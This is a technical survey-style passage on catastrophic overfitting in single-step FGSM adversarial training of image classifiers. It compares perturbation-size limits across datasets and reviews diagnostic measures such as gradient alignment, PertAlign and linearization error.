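After a collapse, a network sometimes classifies FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. This happens when the attack corrects more wrong answers than it introduces. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly. If FGSM makes 20 of those answers wrong but corrects 90 of the 200 wrong ones, accuracy under attack is 87%, compared with 80% on clean images.

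Before the collapse, such corrections are rare because FGSM usually raises the loss. They become common when the loss is lower at the FGSM corner than at the clean image. In the version of FGSM training that Wong and colleagues used, each weight update depends only on the loss at the attacked images, not the clean ones. Once the loss surface bends, training therefore requires a low loss only at the corner.

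Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting". Their evidence is the sweep over step sizes described earlier, in which accuracy was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255. They argue that the network had enlarged the correctly classified region around the attacked point relative to the one around the clean point, so accuracy under attack could exceed clean accuracy.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's earlier measurements agree well with this. In the two epochs before their network collapsed, longer FGSM steps reduced accuracy more than shorter ones, as expected. In the two epochs after, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step, or 1.6/255, and rose with larger steps. Wong and colleagues found the same pattern with PGD. Its perturbations lay mostly near the edge of the box on a robust network, but more often in the interior on a collapsed one.

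Accuracy in the sweep was also high at 6/255 and −2/255, which the training attack did not use, so the name "epsilon overfitting", which suggests that the network has learned one particular distance, does not quite fit. The network seems to classify images correctly across a wide region around the training distance and incorrectly in a narrower band near the clean image. Label leaking may also contribute to the high accuracy, but it would not by itself explain why accuracy falls at 2/255 and recovers farther out.

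### How large the perturbation has to be

A larger ε makes a collapse more likely. The next table gives the largest ε at which CIFAR-10 training did not collapse. Its last row is for DeepFool, a different one-step attack, which treats the classifier as linear, estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps just past it.

| Training attack | Study | Largest ε without a collapse |
|---|---|---|
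| FGSM from the clean image | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 6/255 |
| FGSM from the clean image | Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 5/255 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 1.25ε | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 9/255 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of ε | Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 8/255 |
| One-step DeepFool | Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 6/255 (collapsed at 8/255) |

The random start therefore raises the limit by about 3/255 but does not remove it. Even with the random start, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's networks had no accuracy under PGD at ε = 10/255. The usual test for CIFAR-10 uses ε = 8/255, so success on it is weak evidence that a method would work in a slightly harder setting.

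With a random start, the length of the gradient step seems to matter more than ε itself. Wong and colleagues kept ε at 8/255 and varied the step from 1/255 to 16/255. Accuracy under PGD rose with the step, reaching 46.06% at 10/255, but was 0% for steps above 11/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion varied ε instead and found almost the same limit. Their largest successful step was 11.25/255, and training failed at 12.5/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs with a different learning-rate schedule and found a lower limit. Training collapsed at steps above 8/255, whether ε was 8/255 or 16/255.

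Shorter steps also weaken the training attack, so the best step length is just below the one that causes a collapse, which leaves very little room for error.

### Other attacks and smaller networks

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found the collapse with two-step PGD and with "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation and trains on each batch several times in a row. Both methods collapsed at a higher ε than plain FGSM did. Networks trained with PGD-10 remained robust across the range they tested, with 30.65% accuracy at ε = 16/255 when they kept the best version from each run. A second gradient evidently makes it harder for the network to weaken the attack, but two steps are still too few when ε is large.

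Training with one-step DeepFool collapses differently from training with FGSM. DeepFool's steps vary in length from image to image, whereas FGSM always moves by ε. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run at ε = 8/255, PGD-10 accuracy started to fall at epoch 36 and did not reach zero until about epoch 65. Longer steps remained more harmful than shorter ones throughout, so the network did not develop the band of wrong answers that FGSM overshoots. Instead, the training attack's steps shrank until they did no harm. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggest that this shrinking also slowed the collapse. This is good evidence that overshooting is only one of the ways a training attack can become weak.

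Small networks can also collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse at ε = 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, where PGD accuracy and gradient alignment again dropped at the same time.

### Datasets and chance

The limit on ε depends on the dataset. The training methods that Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared performed about equally well only up to ε = 4/255 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10.

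Two studies trained on ImageNet with FGSM without a collapse, but they used values of ε that are also below the CIFAR-10 limit, so their results do not show that ImageNet is less prone to it. Wong and colleagues used FGSM with a random start and reached 43.43% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255 and 30.18% at 4/255, close to the results of the much slower free adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even plain FGSM did not collapse at these two values, and that gradient alignment declined gradually over the epochs.

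On ImageNet at 6/255, training with the random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 results. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat these runs with many random seeds, so the difference may be due to chance. At 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues trained a network with plain FGSM on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%.

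That network also classified only 15.98% of clean images correctly, compared with 57.26% for one that Teymourian and colleagues trained with their own method. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, plain FGSM training gave 36.54% accuracy on clean images and 0.42% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy therefore does not always rise when FGSM training fails, although Pan saw it rise on CIFAR-10. However, these results come from the end of training and do not show whether the networks were ever robust, so some may have failed in another way.

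Some methods that do well on CIFAR-10 also failed on PathMNIST. The noisier version of FGSM training that de Jorge and colleagues proposed had 74.86% clean accuracy there, but only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. A method that has never collapsed on CIFAR-10 may still collapse on a more difficult dataset.

Near the limit, the outcome depends partly on luck. Pan's one-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs that differed only in their random seed. Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks with the random-start attack of Tramèr and colleagues, and accuracy under PGD averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so some networks were close to zero while others were quite robust. With Wong and colleagues' own random start and a full-length step, the average was 86.21% and the standard deviation 0.75 points. A single successful run is weak evidence that a method is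 stable. Even Pan's four runs with an added safeguard, none of which collapsed, are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

### Robust overfitting is a different problem

A network can also lose robustness slowly during adversarial training. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images declines as training continues, so the final network is not the best one. Leslie Rice and colleagues drew attention to this shortly before Andriushchenko and Flammarion published their study. Stopping training early helps with both the slow and the sudden loss, so they are easy to confuse in a table that gives only the best and final accuracies.

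Robust overfitting and catastrophic collapse differ most clearly on the training images. In robust overfitting, as in ordinary overfitting, the network keeps what it has learned on the training images, in this case robustness, but less of it carries over to new ones. After a catastrophic collapse, PGD fools the network on the training images too. Accuracy under the training attack also jumps when FGSM training collapses, because the attack has become weak, whereas robust overfitting can occur without the attack weakening.

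Andriushchenko and Flammarion experimentally separated the sudden loss of linearity from the slow decline in robustness by adding a penalty that keeps the input gradients aligned during FGSM training. With this penalty, training for up to 200 epochs never caused a collapse, but training beyond 30 epochs still made the network slightly less robust on test images. The two problems therefore need separate remedies.

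## Measures that compare gradients

FGSM treats the gradient at the clean image as valid for the whole perturbation box. This can be tested by computing the gradient at another point in the box and comparing the two. Several measures do this, and they differ in where they compute the second gradient and whether they compare only the gradients' directions or also their sizes.

Most measures that compare gradients use the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b, aᵀb / (‖a‖‖b‖), where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a. The cosine can be negative, down to −1 when the vectors point in opposite directions.

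### Gradient alignment

In symbols, the gradient alignment that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked during the collapse is

E[ cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ],

where E averages over images x and over points x + η drawn uniformly from the perturbation box. If the loss is linear throughout the box, the value is 1. A value near 0 means that the gradient at the clean image says almost nothing about the gradient at a typical point of the box.

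The earlier misdirection example, u − 2 sin u with u between −8 and 8, has a gradient alignment of about −0.21. With a single pixel value, the cosine between two slopes is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The slope, 1 − 2 cos u, is negative at the clean image. It is also negative on 39.3% of the range and positive on the other 60.7%, so the alignment is 0.393 − 0.607.

The cosine divides out the lengths of both gradients, so rescaling the loss does not change it. This suits FGSM, which also ignores the gradient's length. But the cosine gives large entries more weight, while FGSM moves every pixel value equally far. Suppose that the clean gradient has one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 0.1, and that the 99 small entries are −0.1 in the rest of the box. The cosine is then 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. Yet the FGSM step raises the loss by only about 0.1ε (10ε from the large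 entry minus 9.9ε from the others), while the best step raises it by 19.9ε.

Gradient alignment requires one extra forward and backward pass per image for each random point. Its main weakness is that a random point is rarely far from the clean image along any given direction. A full FGSM step moves a CIFAR-10 image by ε√3072 along the FGSM direction, while a random move typically shifts it by only ε/√3 along that direction, which is 96 times less. If the loss bends only along the FGSM direction, the gradient can reverse completely by the end of the step while the alignment stays close to 1.

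### Why the alignment starts high

Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a simple untrained network can't have a very low gradient alignment. The network has one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters to many patches of the image, followed by ReLUs and a weighted sum. The weights are random, the biases are zero and the patches consist of random pixel values. In the limit of infinitely many filters and patches, the alignment is at least 0.5, however large ε is.

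Each filter on each patch is a unit, and the gradient is the sum of the contributions from the units that are switched on. The contributions of different filters cancel on average because their output weights are random and independent. The alignment therefore equals the share of switched-on units that stay on when the attacker adds noise. A switched-on unit has a positive input, and the noise is as likely to raise that input as to lower it, so at least half of these units stay on.

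For a small ε the bound is much better. Let a be a unit's input divided by the length of its filter. The alignment is then at least

1 − √2 · ( E[ exp(−a²/ε²) ] )^½,

which is close to 1 when most inputs are large compared with ε. In simulations with 3 × 3 filters on colour images, both the alignment and this bound stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 for every ε up to 0.1, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

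This helps explain why FGSM starts with useful gradients and training works at first. The proof covers only one layer, but the deep network that later collapsed also started with a high alignment of 0.85. The proof does not apply to later epochs, because trained weights are no longer random and independent.

The alignment can fall below 0.5 in a network with one filter. If all the output weights have the same size, the alignment is the number of patches on which the filter is on both before and after the noise, divided by √(number on before × number on after). For example, if the filter is on for 10 of 100 patches, and the noise leaves those 10 on and switches on 40 more, the alignment is 10/√(10 × 50), or about 0.45. With random weights and zero biases, this would not happen on average, because about half of the units are on before the noise and about half are on after it.

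### The cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations

Instead of comparing gradients at random points, one can check where a stronger attack ends up:

cos( δ_FGSM, δ_PGD ).

The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations tests the one-step attack directly. If PGD ends at a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, as FGSM does, the cosine equals 1 − 2q, where q is the share of pixel values that the two attacks move in opposite directions. Two unrelated attacks disagree on half of the pixel values, which gives a cosine of 0. *ZeroGrad* reports that q rose from 17.58% one epoch before a collapse to 48.53% one epoch after it, when the attacks agreed barely more often than chance.

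*Measuring the False Sense of Security* computed the cosine with PGD-10 for 25 CIFAR-10 networks. The table lists six of them at ε = 8/255. CURE is a training method that penalizes curvature, and Feature Scatter is another published defense.

| Network | Cosine | Accuracy under FGSM | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.72 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| FGSM training, no collapse | 0.70 | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
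| FGSM training, collapsed | 0.07 | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 0.77 | 40.5% | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% |

The cosine clearly separates the collapsed network from the healthy FGSM-trained one, but the ordinary network, which never trained against an attack, scores as low as the collapsed one. A low value therefore shows that FGSM is a poor substitute for PGD on that network, but not that training weakened the attack. To show that, you need to compare the value with an earlier one from the same network, or with the value of a robust network that has the same architecture. The preprint recommends the second comparison because the measure depends on the architecture.

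Another limitation of the cosine is that it compares FGSM with PGD, which can also fail. PGD missed adversarial examples on Feature Scatter, where AutoAttack lowered the accuracy by another 28.5 points, so even a cosine of 1 would not be reassuring there.

A cosine well below 1 can also be harmless. If the loss barely depends on half of the pixel values, and FGSM and PGD move those in unrelated directions but agree on all the others, the cosine is 0.5 even though both attacks reach almost the same loss. This may partly explain why even healthy networks score only about 0.7.

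The cosine ignores length, so it can't show that a step is too long. On the curved three-input loss used earlier, the FGSM step at ε = 0.5 overshoots so far that it lowers the loss, yet its cosine with the best perturbation is 0.93.

The measure needs ten forward and backward passes per image with PGD-10, compared with two for gradient alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a very high correlation between the two measures in all their experiments, so gradient alignment is often a reasonable substitute that takes less computation. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* also tried the average cosine between the perturbations of consecutive PGD iterations, to see how much PGD had to change direction. The average was 0.59 for the PGD-trained network and 0.06 for the collapsed one, so this measure leads to much the same conclusion with the same amount of computation.

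### Eigenvalues of the input Hessian

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, has 3,072 rows and columns for a CIFAR-10 image. Its eigenvectors are directions v for which Hv = λv, so moving along v changes the gradient only along v, at the rate λ. The surface bends upward along v if the eigenvalue λ is positive and downward if it is negative. If all eigenvalues are zero throughout the box, the loss is linear there.

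An eigenvalue is hard to interpret without the length of the step. In the overshoot curve 3 + t − t²/6, t is the average movement of all 3,072 pixel values in the FGSM direction, in units of 1/255. The curve's only non-zero eigenvalue is small, at −1/(3 × 3072) or about −0.0001, but the full FGSM step has a Euclidean length of 8√3072, or about 443. The second-order term is half the eigenvalue times the square of this length, or about −10.7, which outweighs the linear gain of 8.

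The sign matters too. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* gives bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example when the largest eigenvalue ν is positive. If the gradient has length 1 and lies along the corresponding eigenvector, and the loss has to rise by 1 to change the label, the distance is

(√(1 + 2ν) − 1) / ν.

This approaches 1 as ν approaches zero, and is 0.73 for ν = 1 and 0.5 for ν = 4. Upward curvature therefore makes the network easier to attack, and a step along the gradient increases the loss more than the linear approximation predicts. A large eigenvalue alone does not imply that one-step attacks will fail.

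The same paper measured the curvature profile, which is the sorted list of all 3,072 eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images. It used an 18-layer ResNet with ordinary training, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN. Only a few eigenvalues were large. Training the network for 20 more epochs on DeepFool examples (10 on SVHN) made these eigenvalues much smaller and the surface much closer to linear. Fine-tuning with CURE instead of DeepFool examples produced a very similar profile.

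After the extra training, the accuracy gap between the one-step and multi-step attacks also shrank, from about 38 points to 4. At ε = 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps, while the retrained network had 61.0% and 56.9%. This is good evidence that a one-step attack does better relative to a multi-step one when curvature is lower. But the network learned from DeepFool examples, so we can infer little from it about training with FGSM.

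The extra training also brought the direction of strongest curvature closer to the gradient. The average absolute cosine between the gradient and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue rose from 0.43 to 0.90, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. If the two were exactly parallel, moving along the gradient would change its length but not its direction. A measure based on cosines may therefore miss much of the curvature that remains in such a network.

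### Finite differences and ReLU networks

For a network with one hidden layer, the Hessian of an output score is

H = Σⱼ aⱼ σ″(wⱼᵀx + bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and bias of hidden unit j, aⱼ is its output weight and σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out this direct dependence on σ″. For a ReLU, σ″ is zero except at the crease, which is why the Hessian at the clean image misses the jumps in the gradient nearby.

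A finite difference avoids the problem by comparing gradients a distance h apart:

Hz ≈ ( ∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x) ) / h.

If a ReLU switches on or off between the two points, the second gradient includes the change. For the earlier one-dimensional loss z − 3 · max(z − 0.05, 0), whose slope drops from 1 to −2 at z = 0.05, a finite difference of the gradient from z = 0 with h = 0.1 gives (−2 − 1)/0.1 = −30.

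The result depends heavily on h. With h = 0.04, the second point is before the crease and the estimate is 0. With h = 0.2, it is −15, because the same jump is spread over twice the distance. A useful h is therefore about as long as the attack's step. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* uses a finite h to measure how the gradient changes across a neighbourhood instead of at a single point.

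*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) objects that CURE, which uses this finite difference, simply penalizes a difference of gradients. That is accurate, but hardly a weakness on a ReLU network, because the true Hessian would leave out the jumps in the gradient.

A finite difference in one direction takes one extra forward and backward pass, the same as gradient alignment. A full curvature profile takes one such pair of passes for each of the 3,072 pixel values, which is far too slow to repeat during training. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is a faster summary to compute, because it equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. The CURE experiments estimated this average with 100 random directions per image. Unlike gradient alignment, all of these quantities grow with the size of the loss and its gradients.

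### PertAlign

Teymourian and colleagues designed PertAlign (short for perturbation alignment) to monitor one-step training at almost no cost. It uses gradients that the training needs anyway. The attack computes the input gradient at its starting point, and the weight update then requires a backward pass at the attacked image. Extending that backward pass by one layer, to the pixels, gives the input gradient there. PertAlign is the cosine between the two:

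cos( ∇ₓL(x′), ∇ₓL(x′ + αv) ).

Here x′ is the clean image plus the random start, α is the step size and v is the direction of the step, usually the sign of the first gradient. The two gradients that PertAlign compares are also those of the first two steps of a PGD attack with step size α. A PertAlign near 0 means that the second step would go in a direction almost unrelated to the first.

To see how PertAlign depends on curvature, write g for the first gradient and g′ for the second.

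1. For a smooth loss and a small α, the second gradient is g′ ≈ g + αHv.
2. Dividing by ‖g‖ does not affect the cosine. It gives g/‖g‖ + αh, where h = Hv/‖g‖.
3. Split h into a part of size k along the gradient and a part h⊥ that is perpendicular to it. The component along g is then 1 + αk, and the perpendicular component has length α‖h⊥‖.
4. The cosine is (1 + αk) / √((1 + αk)² + α²‖h⊥‖²).
5. For small α, this is approximately 1 − (α²/2)‖h⊥‖².

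So

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) ‖h⊥‖².

The derived misalignment does not depend on the part of the curvature that only changes the gradient's length, and it quadruples when the step doubles. The derivation assumes a smooth loss, but PertAlign compares two actual gradients, so like a finite difference it includes the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient.

The approximation is accurate only for short steps. On the three-input loss, with no random start, ‖h⊥‖² is 3.06. At a step size of 0.01, the formula gives a misalignment of 0.00015 and the true value is 0.00017. At 0.1, it gives 0.015 and the true value is 0.044. At 0.5, it gives 0.38, while the true value is 1.79, because the gradient has almost reversed.

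The next table compares the measures on this loss. The slope ratio is the slope at the end of the FGSM step divided by the slope at the start, both measured in the direction of the step. It comes from the same paper, which uses it to choose step sizes.

| ε | Cosine between FGSM and best perturbation | PertAlign | Slope ratio | FGSM gain | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
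| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | −0.48 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | −0.79 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0.70 |

PertAlign falls sharply as FGSM begins to overshoot, while the cosine between the perturbations hardly changes. But PertAlign can be too strict. At ε = 0.2, it has dropped to 0.38, although FGSM still achieves 92% of the best possible gain. The slope ratio is easier to interpret here, since it reaches zero exactly where a longer step would start to lower the loss.

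Teymourian and colleagues observe that gradient alignment is often higher than PertAlign during training. They attribute this gap to curvature, which tends to be higher in attack directions than in random directions. The gap disappears during a collapse, which suggests that the surface has by then become strongly curved in almost every direction.

The misalignment is smallest when Hv is parallel to g. This condition resembles Newton's method for finding the peak of a quadratic surface, but I would not read much into the resemblance, since the condition does not guarantee a successful attack.

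On the overshoot curve, for example, Hv is parallel to g for every step length, so the approximation predicts no misalignment. But the full step goes past the peak to a point where the gradient has reversed, so the true PertAlign is −1.

### Three hard cases

In logistic regression, the loss is curved but its gradient does not change direction as the input moves, so FGSM is exact. Gradient alignment, PertAlign and the cosine between FGSM and PGD are therefore all exactly 1. The Hessian is misleading here because its largest eigenvalue is 3.3 for the earlier model with weights (3, −1, 2) and a margin of 0.5, even though this curvature does not weaken the attack.

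Gradient alignment and PertAlign can be low even when the gradient is close to zero and the network is robust. Suppose the loss is 0.05 + 0.001(u − 2 sin u) for u between −8 and 8. It never exceeds 0.057, so the network is robust on this image. But the gradient alignment is still −0.21, the same as for the full-sized ripple, and PertAlign without a random start is −1. The finite difference is a better guide here because it shrinks along with the loss. If the computer rounds a gradient to exactly zero, the cosine is undefined, and software that adds a small constant to the denominator returns 0. Images on which the network is very confident and robust can therefore make an average over many images look worse.

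Gradient alignment can miss a sharp bend in the loss that random points rarely reach. Suppose the loss is linear until the pixel values have moved by an average of 1/255 in the FGSM direction, and then bends steeply downward. A random point in the box at ε = 8/255 typically lies only 0.08/255 along that direction, so the bend is about twelve standard deviations away, and gradient alignment will be 1 no matter how many points one samples. PertAlign detects the reversal because it takes its second gradient at the end of the attack's step.

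PertAlign can fail to detect a different kind of non-linearity, one that distorts the gradient only very close to the clean image. A random start moves the attack out of this region before PertAlign takes its first gradient, so its two gradients point in similar directions even though plain FGSM would fail. Gradient alignment would be low in this case, because it always includes the gradient at the clean image.

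Two gradients can also agree by coincidence. On the full-sized ripple u − 2 sin u, FGSM with ε = 7 moves from u = 0 to u = −7. The slope is −1 at the start and −0.5 at the end, so PertAlign without a random start is 1. But the loss falls by 5.7, which comparing its values at the two points would show.

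## Measures that compare loss values

Unlike the angle between two gradients, measures that compare loss values show how much an attack increased the loss, or how far the linear approximation was off. But they depend on the scale of the loss, so a value that indicates a problem on one network may be normal on another.

### The gap between FGSM and PGD

The simplest of these measures is the difference between the losses that two attacks reach:

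L(x + δ_PGD) − L(x + δ_FGSM).

Ideally, we would measure FGSM's shortfall, the highest loss in the box minus the loss at the FGSM point. PGD's loss never exceeds the highest loss, so the gap (PGD's loss minus FGSM's) can't be larger than the shortfall. A large gap therefore proves that FGSM failed, but a small one doesn't prove that it worked, because PGD may have failed too.

On the overshoot curve 3 + t − t²/6, where PGD takes steps of 2, the gap is 4.00, close to the true shortfall of 4.17. On the ripple u − 2 sin u with ε = 8, where PGD takes small steps from the clean image, the gap is 6.7, only about half the true shortfall of 13.0.

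In real networks, too, a multi-step attack can miss points with higher loss. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with many gradient steps and measured 55.26% accuracy. A stronger attack, which targeted each wrong class separately, lowered this to 49.79%. Comparing FGSM with only the weaker attack would have missed the adversarial examples behind this 5.5-point drop.

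Tramèr and colleagues' ratio of one-step to iterated loss has the same limitation. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so a few images on which PGD drives the loss very high can dominate the average gap in loss. The gap in accuracy avoids this because each image counts only once, but it ignores changes in the loss that don't change the predicted label.

The accuracy gap also depends on the perturbation size ε. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed FGSM-trained network and a PGD-10-trained network at several values of ε.

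| ε in the test | Collapsed, FGSM | Collapsed, PGD | PGD-trained, FGSM | PGD-trained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

On the PGD-trained network, the gap grows from 0.4 points to 14.5 without collapse, as expected from the second-order term. A gap of ten points would therefore be alarming at 3/255 but normal at 13/255. On the collapsed network, the gap is smallest at 3/255, where the FGSM step is short enough to land in or near the band of wrong answers close to the clean image.

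### The error at the FGSM point

Another approach is to compare the loss with the value that the gradient predicts. For the FGSM step, this linearization error is

L(x + δ_FGSM) − L(x) − ε‖g‖₁.

In plain FGSM training this costs almost nothing. The attack already computes the clean loss and its gradient, and the weight update computes the loss at the attacked image. (If the pixel limits cut the step short, gᵀδ replaces ε‖g‖₁.)

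Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, tracked the absolute value of this error, averaged over the training set. During FGSM training, it rose abruptly when accuracy under 20-step PGD fell. It stayed negligible throughout a training run with TRADES, which uses a multi-step attack and penalizes differences between predictions for clean and attacked images. Their FGSM-trained network ended with 78.4% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

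Taking the absolute value of the error discards its sign, which is useful because only a negative error means that the attack did worse than the linear prediction. In the logistic regression example, FGSM is exact and the error is +0.04, because the loss rises more than predicted. On the overshoot curve, the error is −10.67, because the predicted gain is 8 but the loss falls by 2.67.

Li and Yu also give an upper bound on the error, (ε + ‖δ‖₂/√n)‖g‖₁, for any perturbation in the box. The proof replaces the actual change in the loss with ε‖g‖₁, which is only valid if the loss is linear. The loss u² is a counterexample at u = 0, where the gradient and therefore the bound are zero, but moving from 0 to u gives an error of u². Their measurements do not depend on this bound.

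### The worst error in the box

The error at the FGSM point could be small while the loss bends sharply elsewhere. Qin and colleagues instead look for the largest error anywhere in the box:

γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇ₓL(x)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

FGSM's shortfall is at most 2γ, by the same argument as for the earlier bound on curvature, so FGSM must be nearly optimal when γ is small. The true shortfall lies between the FGSM–PGD gap and 2γ, but this range can be wide. On the overshoot curve between t = 0 and t = 8, the error is t²/6, with a maximum of 10.67. The upper bound is therefore 21.3, while the actual shortfall is 4.17.

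Finding γ means running an attack that maximizes the linearization error instead of the loss. Qin and colleagues ran 50 PGD steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each pixel value. This search can stop at a local peak, so the measured value may be lower than the true γ. A large measured value therefore proves that the loss is far from linear, but a small one is weaker evidence that it is close to linear.

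They trained a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps and measured γ on the training images throughout. The last column gives accuracy under the attack that targets each wrong class separately.

| Attack steps in training | Order of magnitude of γ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
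| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

An error of 10 is very large for a cross-entropy loss, since a loss of 10 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.005%. Between two and four steps, γ fell about a hundredfold and robust accuracy rose from zero to nearly its final level. Going from 4 to 16 steps added only 0.23 points to robust accuracy. Low γ and high robust accuracy clearly go together in these five networks, but we can't tell from this comparison which causes the other.

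Theory also explains why a small γ can mean that the network is robust, and not only that FGSM is reliable. Cross-entropy curves upward as the logits change, so a loss that barely curves usually can't be steep either, unless the network gives the correct class a low probability. Qin and colleagues prove that the change in loss predicted by the gradient is at most about √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the correct class.

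For p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, this limit is 0.47. The clean loss is 0.11, so the loss in the box is at most 0.11 + 0.47 + 0.10 = 0.68, just below 0.69. Any loss under 0.69 means the answer must be correct. But the calculation leaves out an error term for bends in the logits, which are creases in a ReLU network. It also applies only to images that the network classifies confidently, so it doesn't guarantee correct answers for a whole test set.

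### Three points on a random line

Searching for the worst error takes far too long to repeat at every training step. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, use random points instead. Their method is called ELLE, and its error takes four steps to compute:

1. Draw two random points xₐ and x_b in the perturbation box.
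2. Draw a random number α between 0 and 1 and take the point x_c = (1 − α)xₐ + αx_b on the line between them.
3. Compute the loss at all three points.
4. Compare the loss at x_c with the interpolated value:

|L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(xₐ) − αL(x_b)|.

The definition averages this difference over random draws, while the training algorithm uses one draw per image and squares the difference. If the loss is linear throughout the box, the difference is zero for every draw.

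This measure needs three forward passes and no input gradients. Avoiding input gradients matters most when a trainer uses the error as a penalty. A penalty built from loss values needs only the usual backward pass, whereas one built from input gradients requires the gradient of a gradient, which makes each training step much slower.

On the overshoot curve 3 + t − t²/6, take the points t = 0 and t = 8 with α = ½. The loss is 3 at the first point and 0.33 at the second, so the interpolated value is 1.67. The true loss at t = 4 is 4.33, which gives an error of 2.67. For any two points on this curve, the error is

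α(1 − α)(tₐ − t_b)²/6.

But random points in a 3,072-dimensional box almost never lie that far apart in t. Each is typically about 0.08 from the clean image in the FGSM direction. If the formula also holds for slightly negative t, the average error is about 0.0004, about 28,000 times smaller than the worst-case error of 10.67. An overshoot along a single direction therefore has almost no effect on this measure, for the same reason that gradient alignment fails to detect it.

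For a smooth loss, Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that the error is approximately

½α(1 − α) |(xₐ − x_b)ᵀH(xₐ − x_b)|.

The line between two random points has a component in nearly every direction, so the error for one pair of points roughly adds up all the curvatures of the surface, and upward and downward curvature can cancel. If a surface bends upward along 100 directions and equally strongly downward along 100 others, the average size of the error is about 8% of what it would be if the surface bent the same way along all 200.

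The error also detects the creases of a ReLU network, because the three points can lie on different linear pieces. For the earlier loss z − 3 · max(z − 0.05, 0), the error is 0.075 at the points z = 0, 0.05 and 0.1.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and computed the error once per epoch. The error jumped when gradient alignment and accuracy under 20-step PGD dropped. With PGD-10 training, the loss stayed close to linear. The error responds little to a bend in one direction, so the jump suggests that the collapse bends the surface in a great many directions. This agrees with the drop in gradient alignment, which is also computed using random points.

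The size of the error is harder to interpret than a sudden increase in it. In the first 15 epochs, the error was about ten times larger in the FGSM run than in a run that penalized it, yet the FGSM-trained network had not collapsed. One version of ELLE therefore reacts only when the error is more than two standard deviations above the average of all earlier values. If the errors were normally distributed, this would happen by chance in about 2% of batches, or about nine times per epoch with 391 batches. That many false alarms is acceptable for switching on a mild penalty, but not for testing whether training has failed.

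### Attacks that lower the loss

A trainer can also count abnormal adversarial examples, which are those on which the attack lowers the loss. If the attack begins with a random shift, the usual definition compares the loss at the shifted image with the loss after the gradient step. FGSM training already computes both losses, so counting the abnormal examples in a batch adds almost no computation.

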